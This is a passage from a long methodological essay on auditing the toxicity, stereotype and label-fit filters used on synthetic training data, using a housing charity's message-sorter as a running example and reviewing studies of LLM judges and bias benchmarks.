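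These are worst cases, and real models' errors aren't distributed so badly. Across nearly all the collections in the study, models that agreed better with people usually distorted the trend less. No model with a kappa of 0.6 or more reversed a trend or produced a significant trend where the human labels showed none. Haiku's kappa was only about 0.25, well below a single rater's 0.43, so an ordinary check would have raised doubts about the model. But kappa was a poor basis for choosing between language models. When Yue and Vance adjusted seven of them to flag as many comments as the crowd did, the two Claude models agreed best with the crowd and distorted the trend most.

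Adjusting for Haiku's overall error rates made its estimated trend less accurate. The standard correction, which follows the same logic as the Rogan-Gladen formula, divides the trend by $s - f$, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If the error rates were the same at every depth, they would shrink the trend by that factor, and dividing would restore it. But Haiku's false alarms had created part of the trend, and the correction enlarged that part. With $s - f$ at about 0.46, it turned a false rise of 0.93 into one of 2.02, roughly doubling the distance from the crowd's answer.

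Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself increased the distortion, as did letting it reason for longer before answering. Eight labelled examples raised its kappa slightly but made the trend less accurate. Showing it the comment each reply answered also made things worse, although that context should help a reader see that "you" is just part of a conversation.

### Sending raters where the answer depends on them

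Yue and Vance repair the estimate with human labels, using a method they call Threadsafe. Each comment has a weight $w_i$, which is how much it contributes to the trend. Comments far above or below the average depth have large weights. A statistical model predicts the probability $p_i$ that raters would call the comment toxic, based on the language model's score, other classifiers and the comment's place in the discussion. The method then sends comments to raters with a probability $\pi_i$ roughly proportional to

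$$|w_i|\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

People therefore read mostly the comments that could move the trend and whose labels are hard to predict. The method starts with a small pilot and continues in four waves, improving its predictions after each one. It always picks some comments at random, in case the predictions are badly wrong. With $Z_i$ equal to 1 if the raters call comment $i$ toxic and 0 otherwise, the estimate is essentially

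$$\hat L = \sum_i w_i p_i + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{checked}} \frac{w_i\,(Z_i - p_i)}{\pi_i}.$$

The first sum estimates the trend from the predictions. The second uses human labels to correct that estimate, as in prediction-powered inference, and removes the predictions' error on average even if the language model is biased. Unlike this method, prediction-powered inference normally uses a uniform random sample, which may contain very few of the comments that matter most.

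In simulated audits, 1,000 human labels typically gave an interval of about half a point either side of the estimate. That is narrow enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93, for which 250 labels were too few. Even 8,000 labels were too few to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no change. The intervals were about a quarter narrower than those from a method that used the same predictions with a uniform sample. Yue and Vance tested the method on collections they had also used to choose its settings, but the intervals were equally reliable with four classifiers they had not used for that purpose.

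The charity only needs to compare false-rejection rates between groups, which is simpler and doesn't require all these methods. It can draw separate random samples from each group's kept and rejected sentences, as it did for the whole batch, and weight the results.

We don't know whether the charity's filter also over-flags "you". The main results come from news comments written by people. Haiku also over-flagged "you" on Reddit, Wikipedia discussion pages and the social network Gab, but less strongly when it was given the same question as each site's raters. In conversations between people and chatbots, a second-person word made no difference overall, though turns with three or more were still flagged more often than turns with none. The charity's sentences are messages to an organisation, and "You still haven't fixed my boiler" is a valid example of a complaint. If the filter flags such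 messages as attacks, it will remove complaints more often than thank-you notes, leaving fewer complaints to train the sorter.

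## Checking for stereotypes

The charity's second check, an LLM judge that looks for stereotypes, rejected 500 sentences. Raters need a definition they can apply to one sentence at a time to decide whether the judge rejected the right ones. Here, a stereotype is a claim that links a group to an attribute. "Our new neighbours are Polish, so the repairs will be done by Friday" uses the word "so" to link Poles to skill at repairs. "Our neighbour Piotr is Polish and he's fixing the boiler" mentions the same group and much the same skill, but it implies nothing about Poles in general.

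An audit form can include fields for the group, the attribute and the words that connect them. If raters can't fill these in, the sentence may still be rude, but it probably isn't a stereotype. Fleisig and colleagues also require the belief to be widely held. For example, a tenant who writes that dentists can't park is generalizing about a group, but few readers will have heard that claim before. Raters may not know how common a belief is, since that depends on the society.

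### Repeating a stereotype and believing it

Five sentences that might turn up in the charity's batch show what raters have to tell apart:

| Sentence | What it does | Can a rater tell from the sentence alone? |
|---|---|---|
| "Travellers always leave a mess, so don't put one next door." | Endorses a stereotype | Yes |
| "The man at number 9 says Travellers always leave a mess." | Mentions it | Partly, since the sender's own view is missing |
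| "People say Travellers leave a mess, but that's nonsense." | Rebuts it | Yes |
| "Give the flat to a Chinese family, they never miss the rent." | Endorses a flattering one | Yes, if the guidelines cover praise |
| "The caretaker fixed the lift and his wife made us tea." | States none | No, the problem appears only if nearly every caretaker is a man |

Small language models often misclassify sentences in which a writer quotes offensive language to reject it. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters classify sentences about autism, then compared the results with labels that two autistic graduate students had agreed on. The models almost always labelled sentences containing a slur as ableist, even when the writer was quoting someone and openly disagreeing. They also flagged "aspie", a dated term, when writers used it to describe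 themselves, as some autistic people do. But they did not flag sentences that called autism an illness or a deficit, even though the prompt included 58 examples in which people had labelled such language ableist. The researchers concluded that the models were matching keywords. They had asked the models for explanations of under five words, which would make almost any reasoning look like keyword matching, but the models' classifications also support the conclusion. Larger and newer models probably do better.

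A written rule about rejected stereotypes may help. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, studied what AI agents wrote about people on Moltbook, a social network for agents. They instructed their judge, GPT-5.1, not to count stereotypes that the author rejects or distances itself from. Applying this rule still required close reading, because the word "not" doesn't reliably show that a sentence rejects a stereotype. For example, "He isn't like other students, he pays on time" exempts one student but implies that the others pay late. Among sentences the team had selected for containing a denial or a contrast, the judge labeled 82% as stereotypes, compared with 25% of those selected as questions.

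Sometimes even a long text doesn't show whether its writer endorses a stereotype. For *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025), four models wrote 100,800 debates between an expert from a "modern" region and one from a "stereotyped" region, choosing the two groups from a list of five. In the English debates on terrorism, the models gave Arabs the "stereotyped" role between 89% and nearly 100% of the time. This may reflect the models' own association of Arabs with terrorism, or the models may have correctly identified the group that people most often stereotype in this way.

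Saeed and colleagues argue that the models were reproducing stereotypes. They point out that the choices changed with the language. In debates on religion, LLaMA-3 gave the role to Arabs in 95% of the English debates and to Indians in 62% of the Hindi ones. But a model that had only learned which stereotypes are common in which places would shift in the same way. The text of the debates is better evidence, because the models wrote detailed arguments tailored to each group. Saeed and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with the neutral labels "Expert A" and "Expert B", which would show which groups the models choose when they aren't asked for a stereotype.

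### Praise

The sentence about Chinese tenants is a compliment, but it is unfair to others on the waiting list and to any Chinese family that falls behind with the rent. Language models seem less likely to refuse positive stereotypes than negative ones. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, asked seven models to complete sentences by choosing a group. For castes, the models refused 8.7% of the sentences with a negative description, such as "polluted", and 1.0% of those with a positive one, such as "pure". For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. When they answered, the models nearly always chose the group that fits the stereotype. Calling Brahmins pure also implies that the castes below them are less pure, so a filter that checks only for insults would let through the positive half of the same belief.

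These models were writing text, not judging it, so a model that writes flattering stereotypes might still detect them as a judge. The charity can check this by having raters label flattering and negative stereotypes separately, then comparing the judge's recall on each.

The rating form also needs a neutral option. Of the 10,943 Moltbook sentences that GPT-5.1 classified as stereotypes of humans, 52% described people without mainly evaluating their morality, friendliness, competence or autonomy, and 85% of those were neither praise nor criticism. Xu and colleagues give the example "Humans have been debating consciousness for millennia". A filter that removed every such generalisation would delete a lot of harmless text, so the guidelines need to specify whether neutral claims count as stereotypes.

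### Patterns across a batch

No rater should reject the sentence about the caretaker and his wife. But if 388 of the 400 caretakers in the charity's batch are men, the sorter may learn to associate the job with men, even though each sentence will pass review. The charity can catch this only by counting the men and women across the batch. It also has to decide what proportion it wants, such as an even split or the share among real caretakers.

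Kumar and colleagues measured such a pattern by having models invent two people from different groups and give each a job. Kimi-K2 gave the lower-status job to the person from the marginalised group in 98% of its answers, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 7%. Either answer would be unremarkable in a single story. The prompt told the models to follow "common societal perceptions", which encourages stereotypes, so Kimi-K2 might do this less often without that instruction. GPT-5.4-mini's 7% is a pattern in the opposite direction, and a batch of stories with almost no minority workers in low-paid jobs would misrepresent those workers too.

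A batch measure should therefore record direction as well as strength. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, had six models choose ten times between a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped version of each post. If a model chose the stereotyped version $X$ times, the score was

$$B = \frac{|X-5|}{5}.$$

A model scores 1 if all ten of its choices are stereotyped or if all ten are counter-stereotyped. Choosing by coin flip would give an average of about 0.25, because ten flips often don't split evenly. The six models averaged 0.29 on negative gender stereotypes in English and 0.20 on positive ones. Their choices were therefore more lopsided on the negative posts, but the scores don't show whether the models favoured the stereotype.

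A stereotype can also go unnoticed when the group is named only in the prompt. In *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026), 12 models received three facts about an imaginary user and then wrote something personal, such as a description of the user's home. In one example, the user was a software engineer, and the model described an apartment with "a modern and functional design". A judge that saw only this description would have no reason to flag it. The study's judge also saw the three facts, so it could detect that the model had filled in missing details with an assumption about software engineers.

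The charity could do the same by showing its judge and raters the prompt behind each message. If a prompt asked only for a Nigerian sender and the model wrote about unpaid rent, the subject came from the model. Any tenant can owe rent, so one such message may be chance. The charity would still need to compare how often unpaid rent comes up for different nationalities.

### Test items that state no stereotype

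A team may test its judge on an existing benchmark, but the items don't always match their labels. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks built from contrasting sentences, including StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, and found that it was often unclear what they measured. Some items expressed no meaningful stereotype. Some pairs differed in more than the group mentioned, and some contrasted a stereotype with an unrelated sentence.

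Suppose an item contrasts "Norwegians eat a lot of salmon" with "Norwegians eat a lot of beef", and the benchmark counts a preference for the first sentence as bias. A model that accurately reflects Norwegian eating habits will score as more biased than one that doesn't, so the item penalises accuracy instead of adding equal noise to every model's score. It would also distort a filter audit. If the salmon sentence is labelled a stereotype and the charity's judge reasonably passes it, the charity will count a miss.

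Later datasets have dealt with parts of the problem. SynthBias, the dataset from *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, tests whether a model's reading of a pronoun depends on gender, as in "The physician praised the nurse for her quick response." It was partly a response to faults in WinoBias, which was supposed to contain sentences where the pronoun could refer to either person but included some where it couldn't. In "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because it was his birthday", for example, "his" clearly refers to the clerk.

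For SynthBias, GPT-4o wrote new sentences with two occupations and one pronoun. Simple rules removed sentences that had the wrong number of occupations or pronouns, or that put the pronoun before both occupations. Crowd workers then took an entrance test of 20 questions (30 according to the paper's appendix). The workers who passed judged whether each sentence made sense and which of the two people the pronoun could refer to. After the vote, 15,878 of the 20,178 sentences remained. The team then doubled the set by adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped, so people had read only one sentence in each pair.

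The votes show that the sentences are clear, but the workers never judged whether anything was a stereotype. The stereotype labels came from US labour statistics, with an occupation counting as stereotypically female if enough of its workers are women. By this rule accountants, 61% of whom are women, count as stereotypically female, though probably few people picture an accountant as a woman. Statistics have the advantage of not depending on who the raters are, but they measure who does a job, which can differ from what people believe about it.

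Sun's audit came closer to meeting the criticism, because people confirmed that each item states a stereotype. Sun searched Reddit for posts that combined a group with a trait, such as women and "caring", in English, Spanish, French and German. Only the search terms were translated, so the posts kept their local wording. Three native speakers then gave each post one of seven labels: no stereotype, or a positive or negative stereotype about gender, race or religion. Sun's team kept a post only if all three chose the same stereotype label. They also checked that the versions naming a different group were grammatical and otherwise meant the same.

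### What unanimity discards

Of the 26,020 candidates that reached the raters, 17,258 passed. The pass rate was 47% in Spanish, 54% in English, 85% in French and 87% in German. The rejected posts include both those that divided the raters and those that all three found free of stereotypes, so these rates don't measure agreement. The rates may be lower in Spanish and English because raters in those languages had to live in the country the post came from, which may have made them more demanding, or because the searches in those languages turned up more harmless posts.

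Requiring all three raters to agree favours blatant cases. If 90% of suitable raters would give a post a particular label, three randomly chosen raters will all give it that label 73% of the time. At 70% the chance is 34%, and at 50% it is about 13%. The finished set therefore contains far fewer debatable stereotypes than Reddit does.

The form made some posts particularly likely to be dropped. Three raters might all see a stereotype in "women are naturally caring", but if only one finds it patronising and marks it negative, the post is dropped. A claim that Black women are aggressive concerns both race and gender, but raters could pick only one and might choose differently. Sun removed quotations and counterspeech before the raters saw any posts.

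This is a reasonable way to build prompts for testing language models, where the stereotype ought to be beyond dispute, but it would make a test of a filter much too easy. A judge that flagged every sentence mentioning a group and a trait would do well, because the set contains few borderline cases and no rebuttals to flag by mistake. The charity should keep its disputed sentences and report the judge's results on them separately.

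### Five validations of automatic judges

The five studies that used or tested automatic judges for this kind of work compared them with people in very different ways:

| Study | What the judge decided | Items checked | Human reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeed and colleagues | Which group a debate had labelled "stereotyped" | 500 debates | Two of the authors | 98.5% agreement with a majority of three judges |
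| Sun and colleagues | Whether a claim about a user was grounded, reasonable, a stereotype or fabricated | 400 claims | One blind annotator | Kappa of 0.86 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Whether a response contained a stereotype | 150 responses | Two of the authors | Kappa of 0.79 |
| Xu and colleagues | Whether a sentence made a general claim about humans | 280 sentences | Majority of three students | Kappa of 0.63 |
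| Rizvi and colleagues | Whether a sentence was ableist | 283 sentences | Two autistic students in full agreement | Frequent errors on quoted slurs and medical language |

The judges in Saeed and colleagues' study had by far the easiest task. The prompt told each model to begin with two lines naming the "modern" and "stereotyped" groups, so the judges only had to copy the names. The paper also reports a figure of 92.0%, apparently for debates where all three judges agreed with the human raters. Copying the names correctly in seven languages was useful for that study, but it is not evidence that the judges would recognise a stereotype in a sentence without a heading.

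The choice of sentences explains part of the gap between the kappas. Xu and colleagues deliberately included many positives, and GPT-5.1 had called 82% of their 280 sentences stereotypes. The three students agreed with each other on 90.2% of the sentences, but their kappa was only 0.60. GPT-5.1 and another model, Gemini 3 Pro, also had 90.2% raw agreement, but their kappa was 0.80. These figures imply chance agreement of about 75% among the students and 50% between the models. The models must therefore have judged a more balanced set, in which at least one of them called about half the sentences stereotypes, so their higher kappa doesn't mean that they understand the task better than the students do.

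The 0.63 also compares GPT-5.1 with the students' majority, which makes it look slightly better against the students' own 0.60. Kumar and colleagues made a fairer comparison by scoring their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, against each author separately. The judge's kappa was 0.79 and the authors' kappa with each other was 0.87, so on this task a second author still agreed with the first more than the judge did. The authors knew the project and its categories well, which probably raised both figures. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the seven models under test, and 150 responses are too few to show whether it was lenient with its own responses.

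Sun and colleagues published the full table of their judge's verdicts. Of its 41 disagreements with the annotator, 13 were over whether an unsupported claim was a stereotype or a plain invention. In one case, a model had added that a user who knits, owns a rare parrot and improvises on the piano also sits in coffee houses. The judge labelled this a stereotype, while the annotator labelled it an invention. Such disagreements matter a great deal for a stereotype filter, but they didn't matter for the study's main purpose, because both labels count as going beyond the evidence. With the two labels merged, kappa rose to 0.90.

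The sample overstates how well that judge finds stereotypes. It contained 100 claims for each of the judge's four labels, and the judge found 85 of the 94 claims that the annotator called stereotypes, a recall of 90%. In the full collection, however, the judge labelled only about 10% of claims as stereotypes and nearly two thirds as reasonable or fabricated. The annotator found stereotypes among 5% of the sampled claims labelled reasonable and 4% of those labelled fabricated. Weighting each label by its share of the full collection lowers recall to about 76%. This estimate is rough because it depends on nine missed stereotypes and one person's opinion.

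Rizvi and colleagues' results appear to differ from the others, but they used small models and took their reference labels from people affected by the language in question. The hard cases in their data were quotations, self-descriptions and prejudice in clinical wording. A judge could get all of these wrong and still score well on a sample that contained few of them. Such errors would barely lower kappa, as would a filter's mistakes about one small group of senders.

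None of these samples resembles the charity's batch of short messages, most of which are harmless. The charity would benefit most from copying the design of the better studies, which use a blind annotator who sees exactly what the judge sees and report a full table of verdicts. It could also add a few dozen sentences that quote or rebut a stereotype and score them separately from the random sample.

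### Who recognises a local stereotype

Raters can flag a belief as a stereotype only if they have met it before, or at least recognise what the sentence implies. The best-known evidence that this depends on where raters live comes from SeeGULL, a dataset that Jha, Davani and colleagues published in 2023. They used language models to generate pairs of a group and an attribute, covering 178 countries as well as individual states in India and the United States, then asked people whether each pair was a stereotype in their society. For some groups, raters in the region and raters in North America judged the same pairs and recognised different stereotypes. How offensive people found the stereotypes also varied around the world.

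SeeGULL also partly avoids the salmon problem, because every item names its group and attribute and people have confirmed that the belief exists. But it is in English, and a list of pairs doesn't show whether a judge can spot the same belief when a sentence only hints at it.

Raters from one place may therefore agree almost perfectly while all missing the same things. Most of SynthBias's raters had their language set to Malaysian or Philippine English, while its stereotypes came from American statistics. This did no harm because the raters only had to work out pronouns, but they would have been poorly suited to deciding what Americans believe about accountants. Xu and colleagues chose students who had never read Moltbook so that the platform's jargon wouldn't bias them, but these students may have missed things that regular readers would understand.

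In Kumar and colleagues' study, three authors who knew the relevant cultures checked the associations behind the fill-in-the-blank items, including those about caste. When two authors later reviewed 200 of the study's stereotype labels, kappa was 0.91. Most of the disagreements concerned illness and party politics, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to beliefs about those subjects being less universal. Half the labels came from tasks in which the prompt had already fixed the stereotyped answer, so the kappa partly shows that the authors accepted their own design.

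Raters sometimes need to know about the group being described, as well as live in the right country. In one sentence from Rizvi and colleagues' data, the writer claims to be low on the autism scale and therefore "basically normal". The human annotators saw the implication that other autistic people aren't normal, but Mistral's explanation was that the sentence normalised different kinds of minds. Many people who know little about autism might read it that way too.

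Some stereotypes are so local that no published dataset will contain them. Suppose the generator picks one up from the charity's example messages and writes, "She's from the Eastfield flats, so ask for the deposit first." A rater from another town would think the landlord was just being cautious and pass the message. The charity's own caseworkers would recognize the stereotype at once, and they could add a few dozen like it to the guidelines before the raters begin.

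## Checking that a text fits its label

The charity's third check flags sentences that don't match their labels, and it removed more sentences than the toxicity and stereotype checks combined. A mislabelled sentence can be polite, but training on it teaches the sorter to classify thank-you notes as complaints.

### The request becomes the label

Synthetic text usually gets its label before it is written, whereas people label real messages after reading them. The charity prompts its generator for a thank-you note and labels the result "thank-you note" before anyone has read it. *FaMTEB* (2025), a collection of Persian-language tests, includes a dataset made this way. A program picked one of four tones at random (formal, casual, childish or literary), GPT-4o-mini rewrote a paragraph in that tone, and the requested tone became the label. PADMÉ's labels also recorded what was requested, and raters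 confirmed only 73% of them before filtering.

Some generators produce the text and the label together. *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026) describes one that writes a scenario, names the emotion in it and explains the choice. The paper says this makes the labels "consistent by construction", but it only guarantees that the label matches how the generator interpreted the scenario. When people inspected the items, they found some labelled emotions that fitted the scenario no better than one of the wrong answers, and some explanations that relied on facts missing from the scenario.

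A label can fail in four ways, which these messages from the charity's batch illustrate:

| Message | Requested label | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Third week without hot water. Thanks for nothing." | Thank-you note | The generator didn't do what the prompt asked |
| "Thank you for fixing the lift, but the hall light is out again." | Thank-you note | It fits two labels |
| "It's happened again, same as in March." | Complaint | It fits only if the reader knows what happened in March |
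| "Our spring newsletter is out, with tips for window boxes." | Thank-you note | It falls outside the task, since no tenant would send it |

Each problem needs a different remedy. The charity can relabel the first message, but the second needs a rule about mixed messages, the third needs more context, and the fourth points to a fault in the prompt. If the only question on the form is "Does the label fit?", the answers will not show these differences. Most raters would answer yes for the second message, although it is also a complaint, and no for the other three.

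It helps to give raters more answer options. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses three for checking facts about products. If a description mentions only a laptop stand's silver finish, the colour "silver" is correct, "black" is incorrect, and a weight of 1.2 kg is unknown. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a study of unhelpful patterns of thought, showed experts each text with two labels in random order, one from a language model and one from an existing dataset. The experts could choose either label, both or neither, or say that one fitted partly. This format suits an audit, but the texts came only from the 32% that the model had given the same label five times, so the experts checked only its most consistent labels.

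Raters can also replace faulty items as they check them. For *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), two people read each of 308 scenarios written to illustrate an emotion and could replace any that seemed unrealistic or ambiguous. This would be impractical for a set of 10,000 messages.

### Automatic checks and their blind spots

One automatic check uses a classifier trained on real, human-labelled text. *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (2026) used a model fine-tuned on restaurant reviews to test whether 1,800 sentences written by a different model matched their intended subjects and sentiments. Sentences from a process that included verification steps matched their labels more often than those from plain prompting.

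Such a classifier was trained on text from real customers, which makes it more independent than a second language model. But it has mostly learned typical wording, which generators also tend to produce. If both associate "thanks" with gratitude, the classifier will pass "Thanks for nothing" as a thank-you note. It may also reject a real thank-you note that uses unusual words. Some evidence suggests that generated text sticks to familiar cues. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) found in *Something Just Like TRuST* that toxicity detectors were 20% more accurate on text by GPT-3 than on text by people.

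An LLM judge can read for meaning, so it has a better chance of noticing sarcasm. *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o score how well each text conveyed its assigned emotion, from 1 to 5. The scores were high, but a judge and a generator trained on much the same text may share clichés about how sad people write. Asking whether a text fits "sadness" also suggests the answer. Hiding the requested label and having the judge choose one is a harder test.

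Teams can also keep only the labels on which several judges agree, though this doesn't remove mistakes that the judges share. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, reports that classifiers trained on such consensus labels matched ones trained on human labels. It also warns that synthetic abuse data can carry or amplify the models' biases.

Polling one model repeatedly is an even weaker check. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 label Polish texts three times for 24 emotions and impressions, such as "funny" or "trustworthy". Agreement on positive labels was 0.93 among the model's runs, but its majority vote agreed with two human raters at only 0.82 and 0.80. The raters agreed with each other at 0.79.

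Those human figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the raters were correcting labels already on the screen. In a trial with two raters and 40 texts, hiding the model's labels lowered agreement only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer, so the team left the labels visible for another 160 texts. That trial was too small to show that the effect of visible labels is small, and Schroeder and colleagues found a far larger effect with 410 raters.

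Research on generated computer code faces the same limit. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) argues that training data can be only as good as the automatic tests that select it, and a human check of those tests found substantial blind spots. Checking whether a thank-you note is grateful is harder still, because there is no test it can pass or fail the way code can.

### ToxiGen

ToxiGen is an early large dataset in which each statement's label came from the request used to generate it. In *TOXIGEN*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) generated 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups to train classifiers to recognise hostility that contains no slurs or swear words. For each group, they collected a set of harmless example sentences and a set of hostile ones. They gave GPT-3 a list of five examples from one set, and GPT-3 had to infer from them what kind of sentence to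 add as the sixth. If the five were hostile, the new sentence got the label "toxic".

For a test set, three people rated each of 792 statements for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. They scored each statement once as if a person had written it and once as if an AI had, and the team used the higher score. Scores above 3 counted as toxic and a score of 3 as ambiguous. Fleiss's kappa was 0.46 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.64. The alpha is probably higher because it treats the three classes as an ordered scale. All three raters agreed on 55% of the statements.

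In a separate comparison of 250 statements, raters judged 95.2% of the statements meant to be benign as benign, but only 67.7% of those meant to be toxic as toxic. When the team steered GPT-3 against a toxicity classifier, raters judged 40.3% of the statements meant to be toxic as toxic in this comparison, but 66.9% in a later, larger sample.

That larger sample contained 8,960 statements from the training data, so it is better evidence than a comparison with 62 toxic requests. The team generated about 95% of ToxiGen without steering. Among statements generated this way, raters agreed with the label on 90% of those meant to be benign and 58% of those meant to be toxic. At these rates, raters would disagree with about a quarter of ToxiGen's labels. Roughly four in five of those would be "toxic" labels on statements that raters didn't find toxic.

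Benign requests succeed more often partly because almost any ordinary sentence about a group satisfies them. A generator that ignored every request and wrote only harmless sentences would match 100% of the benign requests and none of the toxic ones. The charity should therefore report a separate rate for each label. If its generator tends to turn everything into a complaint, the complaint labels will appear very accurate, while many of the thank-you labels will be wrong.

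Some of the requests for toxic statements may have succeeded without the raters noticing. One statement thanked "MGTOW" and called its members great guys. Raters judged it non-toxic, probably because they didn't know that MGTOW is a misogynistic movement. As with the charity's message about March, a rater needs outside knowledge to see that the label fits.

Despite these results, Hartvigsen and colleagues used the requests as training labels, which they describe as "slightly noisy, though largely accurate". That description fits the benign half of the data but overstates the accuracy of the toxic half. Atil and colleagues, who re-annotated part of ToxiGen for their own dataset, call its toxicity labels "particularly noisy". Fine-tuning on the labels still helped one classifier, whose chance of ranking a random toxic post above a random harmless one rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on a set of human-written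 posts. The ToxiGen team also trained a classifier on the 8,960 human verdicts and published its predictions for the whole dataset, so users can compare them with the original labels.

### Synthetic course reviews

Aperstein and Apartsin checked their labels more thoroughly in a more recent paper, *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026). They wanted to train programs to identify the aspects of a course that a student's review mentions, such as workload or exam fairness, and the sentiment expressed about each. For each of 10,000 reviews, their software drew one to three aspects from a list of 20 and chose a positive, neutral or negative sentiment for each aspect. GPT-5-nano then wrote the review, and those aspects and sentiments became its labels.

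The prompt included an instruction to focus on one or two things a student would remember and not to try "to cover every aspect", so that the reviews would sound natural. But about three in ten reviews had three aspects to cover, so a generator that followed this instruction would often leave one out, and the review would not fit its label.

GPT-5.2, acting as a strict judge, checked 250 of the reviews. It found 77% of the requested aspects in the text, but the requested sentiment for only 42%. A cheaper judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then scored all 10,000 reviews by the share of requested sentiments that the text supported. Aperstein and Apartsin compared this second judge with human raters in two ways.

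The first comparison used real reviews that people had already labelled. The team made 1,200 variants, some with the human labels unchanged, some with the sentiments reversed and some with an added aspect that the review never mentioned. Over 2,482 decisions, GPT-4.1-mini's kappa with the human labels was 0.56. It rejected 89% of the reversed sentiments and 87% of the added aspects, but also 31% of the correct labels. These rates imply that about three in ten of the labels it rejected were correct.

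The judge rejected correct labels most often in short reviews. It accepted 61% of the correct labels in reviews with one aspect, which averaged 23 words, and 74% in reviews with four or more, which averaged 110 words. The charity's one-sentence messages are closer in length to the one-aspect reviews, so its label judge may be discarding a lot of good data.

A second judge from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.62 on the same decisions. This is good evidence that the agreement doesn't depend on the judge and the generator being from the same model family. But people wrote these reviews, and a reversed label plainly contradicts its text. A generator's mistakes are often subtler, such as a complaint so mild that it reads as neutral.

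The second comparison is more relevant to filtering because it used the synthetic reviews themselves. Three raters read 300 reviews and marked whether each of 610 requested aspects was present and with what sentiment, without seeing the sentiment the prompt had requested. A majority confirmed 70% of the aspects, but the raters' sentiment matched the requested one in only 38% of cases. Fleiss's kappa among the raters was 0.70 for presence and 0.49 for sentiment.

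Human confirmation rose with the judge's score:

| Reviews by judge's score | Average score | Aspects confirmed by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.10 | 55% |
| Second quarter | 0.42 | 71% |
| Third quarter | 0.73 | 75% |
| Highest quarter | 1.00 | 79% |

The score is informative, but it doesn't cleanly separate good labels from bad ones. In the highest-scoring quarter, the judge had accepted every requested sentiment, but the raters found only four-fifths of the aspects. Across the sample, the raters and the judge agreed on whether an aspect was present 76% of the time. If the judge found about as many aspects present as GPT-5.2 had, this agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4, compared with 0.56 on real reviews.

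The raters saw only aspects that the generator had been asked to include. The form had no decoys, so nobody could tell if a rater was too ready to answer "present". The check also couldn't detect unrequested aspects, as Aperstein and Apartsin acknowledge. It would miss a case like the charity's thank-you note that is also a complaint.

### Presence and tone

The generator followed requests about presence more often than requests about sentiment, and the raters also agreed with one another more about presence. The difference in agreement is easier to explain. A rater can point to the words "two essays a week" to show that a review mentions workload. The rater's judgment of whether the student minded the essays may depend on the rest of the review and on where the rater draws the line between neutral and slightly negative.

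The generator's sentiment errors may come partly from the requests. The software drew the sentiment for each aspect independently, so the requests included mixed opinions much more often than real students express them. A generator that gives the whole text one overall sentiment will cover the right aspects but get some of their sentiments wrong.

In a test on 30 other reviews generated from the same prompt, GPT-5.2 found the requested sentiment for 74% of the aspects, a much higher figure than for the full dataset. Aperstein and Apartsin attribute the difference to drift during large-scale generation. But each review is a separate request, so scale alone shouldn't matter, and something else about the large run probably differed.

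Tone isn't always harder to check than aspects are. On the real reviews, the judge caught reversed sentiments about as often as invented aspects. Praise and criticism may be easy to tell apart when the wording is plain, and most of the difficulty probably comes from understatement, irony and mixed feelings.

Other studies partly support the distinction. *What About Emotions?* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 labelled political texts accurately when the task was simple but struggled with subjective judgments such as sentiment. Atil and colleagues trained six students to label which social group a text was about and whether it was toxic. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.66 for the group and 0.56 for toxicity. However, in Social Bias Frames, an earlier dataset they cite, agreement on the two was almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.51.

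In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had GPT-4o mini label each line of 20,000 web documents as clean or as some kind of low-quality text. They grouped the labels into nine classes, most of which describe what a line is, such as a citation, a navigation menu or a legal notice. The model was labelling existing text, so a mismatch could not come from a generator ignoring its instructions. Two people checked the labels on 726 lines. Their agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.79 and 0.60, an average of 0.70. For the simpler choice between clean and not clean, the average was 0.73.

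The agreement is respectable for mostly factual labels, but the raters saw the model's label before giving their own, which may have raised agreement. The human check also can't show whether tone was harder to judge, because only 0.7% of the collection's lines were offensive, or about five in a sample of that size.

The evidence on individual classes comes from a classifier that Henriksson and colleagues trained on the model's labels. It had the most trouble separating offensive content from the other classes and the least trouble with citations. Offensive content was the rarest class, but legal notices were nearly as rare and easier to tell apart, so rarity probably isn't the whole explanation. The result is consistent with tone being harder to judge, but it measures how well one model can learn another's labels, not whether people agree with them.

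A label's frequency can also hide the difference. Small models that Langner and colleagues fine-tuned on DeepSeek's labels reached F1 scores of at least 0.93 for "trustworthy", which is a matter of opinion, but no more than 0.82 for "vulgar", which a rater can often settle by pointing to a word. F1 isn't corrected for chance, so it favours labels that apply to most texts.

The charity's raters can usually tell from the words whether a message asks for something, but they have to judge tone to tell thanks from sarcasm. For the next audit, the charity could hide the requested label and ask raters to tick every label that fits, with "none of these" and "can't tell" as further options. It could also draw extra thank-you notes from both the kept and the rejected messages, because its judge and its raters are most likely to get those labels wrong.

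## Whether approved data train better models

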